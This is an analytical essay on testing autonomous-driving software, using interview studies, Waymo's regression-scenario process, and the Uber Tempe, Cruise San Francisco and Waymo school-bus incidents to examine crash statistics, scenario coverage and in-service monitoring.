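Interviews give a broader view of the industry, though usually without company names. For *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), Lou, Deng and colleagues interviewed ten developers at ten companies about their methods and difficulties. They then sent 1,978 surveys and received 100 complete responses. More than half of the respondents worked at research institutes and only 7% at traditional carmakers, so the survey's percentages may not represent the industry.

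| What developers need | Share who called it important or very important |
|---|---|
| Better tools for labelling recorded data | 68% |
| Ways to find rare and unexpected situations | 63% |
| Better tools for building complex scenarios | 51% |
| Faster testing | 48% |

Labelling means marking every car and pedestrian in a recording so that a program can check whether the software recognised them. Lou and colleagues reviewed 42 research papers on testing and found that the need to identify unexpected situations had received the most attention. Developers also had more ordinary problems with writing and setting up scenarios. A simple cut-in took 258 lines of code in OpenSCENARIO, and two interviewees said that setting up scenarios on a track often took two weeks to a month.

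For *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios*, Song, Engström and Runeson (2023) asked 13 people at seven companies in Sweden how they find critical scenarios. Engineers still chose most scenarios by hand. The participants defined "critical" differently. Ten used it for situations that could cause harm, but one included any failure of a sensor to detect an object, and another meant very rare situations.

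Two engineers at one company said they leave critical scenarios until late in development, because early software may fail even in simple traffic. A program that searches for rare failures is of little use that early. Another interviewee said that expert knowledge is a good foundation but soon reaches a limit in coverage.

Automated driving systems have changed since Lou and colleagues interviewed ten developers, none of whom worked on end-to-end driving models. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) draws on discussions with four professionals about both modular and end-to-end systems, followed by a survey of 100 practitioners and researchers.

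In the most recent interview study, *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) spoke to nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries about how companies decide that they have tested enough. The companies used requirements set in advance, coverage figures, mileage targets and engineers' experience. Time and money also limited the testing, and teams sometimes had to accept known weaknesses.

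The practitioners described 13 challenges. They had practical ways to collect more scenarios or make simulations more realistic, but no general solution for failures they could not reproduce. They also did not know how to define "safe enough" or build a convincing safety argument for software that learns from data. One engineer said that a neural network can behave differently after engineers compress it to fit the vehicle's computer, so they have to repeat the simulations with the compressed version. A study on an office workstation could easily miss this problem.

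The samples are small, and the researchers already had contact with many of the participants or their companies. Still, participants in the 2026 interviews wanted to know when testing is complete, as did the carmaker's practitioners in the earlier review. Much academic work is about finding new failures, but engineers also need help reproducing a failure, finding its cause and deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

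### From a road event to a regression test

Developers repeat regression tests after each change to check that the software has not become worse. In the survey by Lou and colleagues, 55% of respondents agreed that replaying recorded drives in a simulator is useful for testing new releases.

Suppose a robotaxi with a safety driver is travelling at 40 km/h when a car pulls out of a driveway and stops across the lane, 20 metres ahead. The safety driver brakes. Waymo's papers describe most of the steps that would follow:

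1. **Logging.** The vehicle stores its sensor data, position, speed and acceleration. Engineers elsewhere told Song and colleagues that complete logs can be hard to obtain, especially from vehicles in other countries.
2. **Simulating what would have happened.** According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), engineers start from the moment before the safety driver took over and let the same software version continue. They check whether the simulated car would have overlapped with any other road user. If the car behind would have hit it, they also need to model how that driver would have reacted.
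3. **Checking the library.** Engineers look for an existing scenario that covers the event.
4. **Reconstruction.** If there is none, they turn the recording into a scenario, stage the event on a track or build it in software.
5. **Variation.** They change the speeds and distances to create a family of concrete scenarios.
6. **Setting a pass criterion.** They run the model driver through the same scenarios.
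7. **Rerunning.** The new scenarios join the set for later releases.

The table shows invented results for five versions of the driveway event.

| Distance to the car | Model driver | Current release | Repaired release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 m | Crash | Crash | Crash |
| 16 m | Crash | Crash | No crash |
| 18 m | No crash | Crash | No crash |
| 20 m | No crash | No crash | No crash |
| 22 m | No crash | No crash | No crash |

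At the original 20 metres, the current release would have stopped in time, so the safety driver did not need to brake. But the variations reveal a weakness at 18 metres. The current release crashes three times and the model driver twice, so the current release fails in this family. The repaired release crashes only once. However, Waymo compares totals for whole groups of scenarios, so better results in other scenarios could hide the one extra crash here.

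A worse score does not always mean worse driving. Kusano and colleagues found that a new software release had more simulated collisions than the previous one in one group of pedestrian scenarios. The older software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new version braked earlier and harder. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no change, since the group still met the pass criterion. That decision may have been right, but it shows that testing still involves engineers' judgement even when the criterion is a number.

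Keeping the scenarios fixed makes releases comparable, but developers risk gradually tuning the software to the set, particularly because Waymo can use the same scenarios to test individual changes during development. Fresh data reduce this risk. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes "simulated deployments", which estimate the collision rate from much more varied driving. The company did not consider either simulation or road driving enough on its own to decide whether a system was ready.

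### What outsiders cannot check

People outside Waymo could repeat part of the Chandler study because Arizona's crash records are public, but they could not run Waymo's software or simulator. For the 13,000 scenarios, they could not check the selection either.

Waymo chose the scenarios, the model driver and the simulator, and each choice can change whether the software passes. Suppose the software crashes in 45 scenarios of one group and the model driver crashes in 40, so the software fails. If Waymo made the model driver respond a tenth of a second later, the model driver's car would travel another 1.1 metres at 40 km/h before braking. It might then crash in 50 scenarios, and the same software would pass. Waymo says it tightens its targets over time, but Kusano and colleagues do not publish the response times.

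A similar problem arises when companies keep failures private. If a company reports few failures, outsiders can't tell whether there were few to find, it searched badly, or it kept most of them to itself. Waymo now publishes crash rates from its driverless service, but outsiders can't tell from those rates whether its scenario tests predicted the crashes.

Companies have reasons for secrecy. Schnelle and colleagues say that details of a system's design, performance and operating conditions may be proprietary. In the Swedish interviews, Song and colleagues asked for general views to avoid conflicts with the companies' confidentiality rules. Recordings from public roads also raise legal problems, since some countries restrict the transfer of data abroad and companies may have to remove sensitive information first.

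These reasons apply more strongly to sensor data and software than to totals. Waymo could publish the number of collisions in each of its 35 groups, alongside the model driver's number, without revealing how its software works. One practitioner in the 2026 interviews complained that developers rarely share comparable results, and participants suggested common benchmarks that companies could use without disclosing proprietary systems.

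An assessor could check the rest confidentially. If they reran 60 randomly chosen scenarios from the 13,000 and every result matched the company's report, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the reported results were wrong. To look for missing scenarios, they would also need the company's records of road events, such as the 419 events that Waymo reviewed.

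## What public-road operation reveals about the tests

Outsiders can see little of a company's scenario tests. After a serious failure on the road, however, investigators can obtain the vehicle's data, and American manufacturers must file a report when they recall a defective product. These records show in detail what the software did but contain much less about earlier tests. A failure on the road doesn't prove that nobody had tested for it, because the company may have run the scenario in a form the vehicle could pass.

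### Tempe, 2018: a woman pushing a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle with a safety operator in the driver's seat killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 71 km/h. Braking at the system's limit of 7 m/s², the car could have stopped in about 28 metres.

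| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
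| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing the road. By the time it predicted a collision, stopping would have required harder braking than the limit allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it worried about false alarms and expected the operator to take over. It had also decided that the car should not brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact, and the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

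Several conditions had to coincide for the software to fail. It did not expect pedestrians to cross the road except at a marked crossing, but it could sometimes predict that they would from their movement, as long as it kept recognising them as pedestrians. It could therefore have passed a test with a dummy that it recognised immediately.

Uber knew that people cross between junctions. Trainee operators practised with motorised jaywalker dummies, and the fleet had already driven this route about 50,000 times. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the system's limitations. That finding concerns design and risk management and does not establish whether Uber had ever tested the software itself on such a crossing.

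Uber then changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed and to account for people crossing anywhere. It removed the delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could only soften the impact. By a rough calculation, braking that way from the moment the system predicted the collision would have cut the impact speed to about 37 km/h. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its newer software recognised the woman 88 metres away and braked in time.

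### San Francisco, 2023: after the first impact

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), by a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, combines the timelines from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned.

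The robotaxi had tracked the woman as she crossed its lane and stopped in the next one. Almost five seconds before the robotaxi hit her, its predicted paths for her and the other car were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for collisions between other road users. Immediate braking when she came back into the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead, would have avoided contact, but the software sent the braking command half a second later.

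The car then misclassified the collision as a side impact and, about a twentieth of a second after stopping, set off again to pull over. By then the woman was partly under the car, whose body blocked much of the laser sensors' view, although a side camera still showed her legs.

A manoeuvre that Cruise had designed to reduce risk caused the worst of the harm. A vehicle could pass one test of whether it stops after hitting a pedestrian and another of whether it pulls over after a side impact, and still fail when the two situations occur together. Thorn and colleagues had recommended running scenarios in sequence for similar reasons.

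Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes three weeks of data review and simulation, all after the crash. It mentions no earlier tests of this situation, though there may have been some. Koopman quotes staff who called tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". They may well have thought the same before the crash, though this is a guess.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed the collision detection so that the car would have stayed where it was. The recall did not address the late braking. Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove 5 million miles before launch would have a 5% to 39% chance of encountering the problem at least once.

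### School buses, 2025: stopping and setting off again

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop sign out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis sometimes stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove past it while the lights were still flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to an interaction between two parts of the software. An older feature kept the robotaxi from blocking priority vehicles, which included school buses. In a release dated 20 August, Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated the robotaxi as blocking the bus and moved it out of the way.

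School officials in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 such passings after the school year began in August, according to Good Morning America. Bus cameras recorded them, and nobody reported an injury. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault.

Waymo's filing has no information about school-bus tests of the August release. The company may have had no such tests, the simulated buses may not have triggered the new predictions, or the tests may have ended too soon. In the sample procedure from NHTSA's 2018 framework, an oncoming car passes the test if it stops before its front bumper goes past the bus's front bumper. A robotaxi that stopped correctly and drove off five seconds later could pass, unless the testers kept watching until the bus retracted its stop sign.

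The first event that Waymo knows of took place on 22 September. The company installed a repair in all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and decided on a formal recall in December. It considered the repair sufficient and declined a request from the Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 3 December, NHTSA sent Waymo a letter asking about the company's approach to safety around stopped buses, as Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reported.

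### Crash rates in service

Waymo also had a strong overall safety record when it announced the recall. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* quotes the company as reporting 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes. In Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), Waymo says its rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians is 92% lower than that of human drivers.

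These differences are large, and they come from real traffic, so they don't depend on a simulator's accuracy. But Waymo calculated them itself, and a percentage without the number of crashes behind it doesn't show the margin of error. If human drivers would have had 22 serious crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had 2, the reduction would be 91%, but with so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval would run from 67% to 99%. With 20 crashes instead of an expected 220, the reduction would be the same, but the interval would run from 86% to 94%.

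The result also depends on the human benchmark. Robotaxis drive in selected cities, so the comparison needs human crash rates from the same kinds of road. The human rate can look too low because drivers often don't report minor crashes, while robotaxi companies must. Even a large fleet may have driven too few miles for a reliable comparison of death rates, as the RAND calculation shows.

### Why a good average can hide a repeated failure

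The school-bus passings added nothing to Waymo's crash rate, because none of them ended in a collision. Even if some had, the rate might hardly have changed. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles and has 60 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 300. Its cars encounter stopped school buses 20,000 times and wrongly pass them 200 times. If one wrongful passing in 1,000 injures a child, the fault adds 0.2 expected crashes to the 60. The fleet still has about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, although its cars keep breaking a rule that protects children.

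A cumulative crash rate also responds slowly to new software. If a company drove 95 million of its 100 million miles with older releases, a new release that crashes twice as often raises the overall rate by only 5%. Meanwhile, every vehicle with that release has the same fault. This is a disadvantage compared with human drivers, whose bad habits differ, but one repair can correct the whole fleet.

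The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes Cruise's response to the San Francisco crash in a review that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The day after the crash, safety and engineering staff raised the question of grounding the fleet until they had a repair. The chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case", and he and another manager decided that, given the fleet's overall record, the data did not justify a shutdown. Cruise later estimated that the event was rare, but a good record in ordinary traffic was no evidence that the car would behave properly with a person underneath it.

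The EU's targets partly address this problem by requiring that risk not rise in any safety-relevant scenario, however good the overall result is, but an authority can apply that rule only to scenarios it has thought of.

### Are there too many rare situations to list?

Koopman argues that robotaxis will face many severe and messy situations that their designers regard as unforeseeable, and that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. For example, the pedestrian in San Francisco might have run back in front of the robotaxi if she had seen the other car coming, which would have been a different scenario with much the same danger. Neurohr and colleagues also doubt that anyone can guarantee a complete list of scenarios.

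How much this matters depends on how the rare situations are distributed. Suppose a robotaxi meets a dangerous surprise once every 10,000 miles in each of two hypothetical cities.

| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 10 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | Once in 100,000 miles | Once in a billion miles |
| Surprises in 10 million miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen at least once | All 10 | About 1,000 |
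| Rate of unlisted surprises afterwards | Zero | Once every 10,100 miles |

Turning every surprise into a scenario would solve the whole problem in City A but only 1% of it in City B. Real traffic is a mix of the two. Many of the gaps Waymo's engineers found in their scenarios involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways, and a company can add such cases to its list.

Supporters of safety cases can reply that the list of test scenarios need not be complete, because tests are only one part of the evidence. A general rule can cover situations that nobody has listed. Koopman, for example, suggests that after a collision the car should wait briefly for remote staff before it moves. In San Francisco, remote staff connected to the vehicle within five seconds of the impact, and some of them could see and hear what had happened. If the car had waited, it would not have dragged the woman,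 even if nobody had anticipated a pedestrian being thrown from the next lane.

General rules have drawbacks, though. A robotaxi that waits after every bump blocks the road, and Cruise had already faced criticism for stranded vehicles. Uber delayed emergency braking to avoid needless stops. A manufacturer therefore still has to test how its general rules work, including in situations its engineers did not design them for.

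The reply also depends on monitoring to correct whatever the safety case got wrong. Monitoring works well when a fault produces many harmless warnings, as the school-bus fault did, but badly when the first sign of the fault is a death. I find Koopman's argument convincing as an objection to treating a scenario list as proof of safety, but it gives no reason to stop making lists, since the kinds of surprise in City A are worth removing.

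### What manufacturers must monitor and report

The European Commission's rules define in-service monitoring as data that the manufacturer collects, together with data from other sources, as evidence of how safely the system performs on the road. In-service reporting covers the data that the manufacturer passes on as evidence of that performance. The other sources matter because a vehicle may not record its own mistake as a mistake. In Austin, cameras on the buses provided an independent record.

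The UN rules also require monitoring and reporting, and countries are already discussing changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission proposed amendments on safety management and in-service monitoring in October 2026. In September, the United Kingdom had listed open questions about what manufacturers must report and record after a vehicle brings itself to a safe stop because of a collision, fault or similar problem. Cruise's car did much of its damage while trying to reach such a stop, so a report that ended at the first impact would omit that damage.

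At the time, NHTSA required an account of events before, during and after a crash. Cruise's first two reports on its San Francisco crash, due within one day and ten days of it, left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Only the third, in November, included the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that a paralegal had prepared the first two reports with little oversight from the company's lawyers. NHTSA received a full video on the first day, but a scenario built only from those two reports would have ended before the dragging.

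### Turning a crash into scenarios

A company can reconstruct a reported event, vary it and add the results to its regression tests. Volvo, which had built the car, did this for its own emergency braking system after the Tempe crash. Uber had switched that system off during automated driving because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo's engineers simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement, varying her walking speed and crossing angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

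The NTSB used these results, along with track tests, to argue that Uber had removed a useful layer of protection. Uber later solved the interference problem and kept Volvo's system on. But the same 20 scenarios would be a poor test of Uber's repaired software. They assumed perfect sensors and a woman walking in a straight line at a constant speed, whereas Uber's software had failed because it could not classify her consistently. A useful regression test would need realistic sensor data and objects that are hard to classify, such as a person pushing a bicycle or a shopping trolley.

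The other two cases need longer scenarios. For the Cruise crash, the test should continue after the first impact and fail any car that moves before it has located the pedestrian. For the school bus, the test should continue until the lights stop flashing, with other traffic around the bus to provoke the prediction error.

### Near misses as an earlier warning

Learning from crashes is slow because a company has to wait for them to happen. GlobalAutoRegs summarises research that the European Commission presented in October 2026 on safety performance indicators, which measure how safely a system drives in service. Lagging indicators count outcomes such as crashes and injuries, while leading indicators count what tends to come before them, such as near misses and risky behaviour.

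The researchers used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, the American study of volunteer drivers that Olleja and colleagues also drew on, to test how well simple measures could tell crashes from normal driving. Distance to the vehicle ahead had an area under the curve of 0.883, and time to collision (TTC) had one of 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that, for a randomly chosen crash and a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, the measure rates the crash as more dangerous 88% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

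This is good, but not enough to predict individual crashes. A measure with that score might flag 80% of the drives that end in a crash and 20% of those that don't. If one drive in 10,000 ends in a crash, a million drives would produce 80 correct warnings and about 200,000 false ones. The scores also don't show how early the warning comes. Two vehicles are always close together just before they collide, so a measure taken at the last moment would score well without being useful.

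Leading indicators are more useful for following a whole fleet. The data contain almost four near-crashes for every crash, so a company that counts near-crashes needs only about a quarter of the driving for the same statistical precision. The ratio can be much higher for conflicts with pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation of Cruise, counts 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians but only five collisions. If conflicts rose from 100 a month to 200, the company would notice at once. At the same ratio, collisions would rise from about one every two months to one a month, which could easily be chance.

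The comparison is valid only if conflicts and collisions rise together. The Commission's figures come from human drivers, and the link between small lapses and serious crashes is less certain for software. A vehicle that measures its own near misses also depends on its own perception. Uber's software did not place the woman in the car's path until the last 1.5 seconds before impact, so if she had got across just in time, it might have recorded the conflict as much milder than it was.

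An indicator that counts broken traffic rules would have revealed the school-bus fault, but distance and TTC would not, because a robotaxi that passes a bus when no child is in the road has no near miss. Waymo found the cause in October 2025 while analysing a rise in the number of times its cars had passed buses with their stop signs out. But a company has to decide which behaviours to count, and it can overlook one just as it can overlook a scenario.
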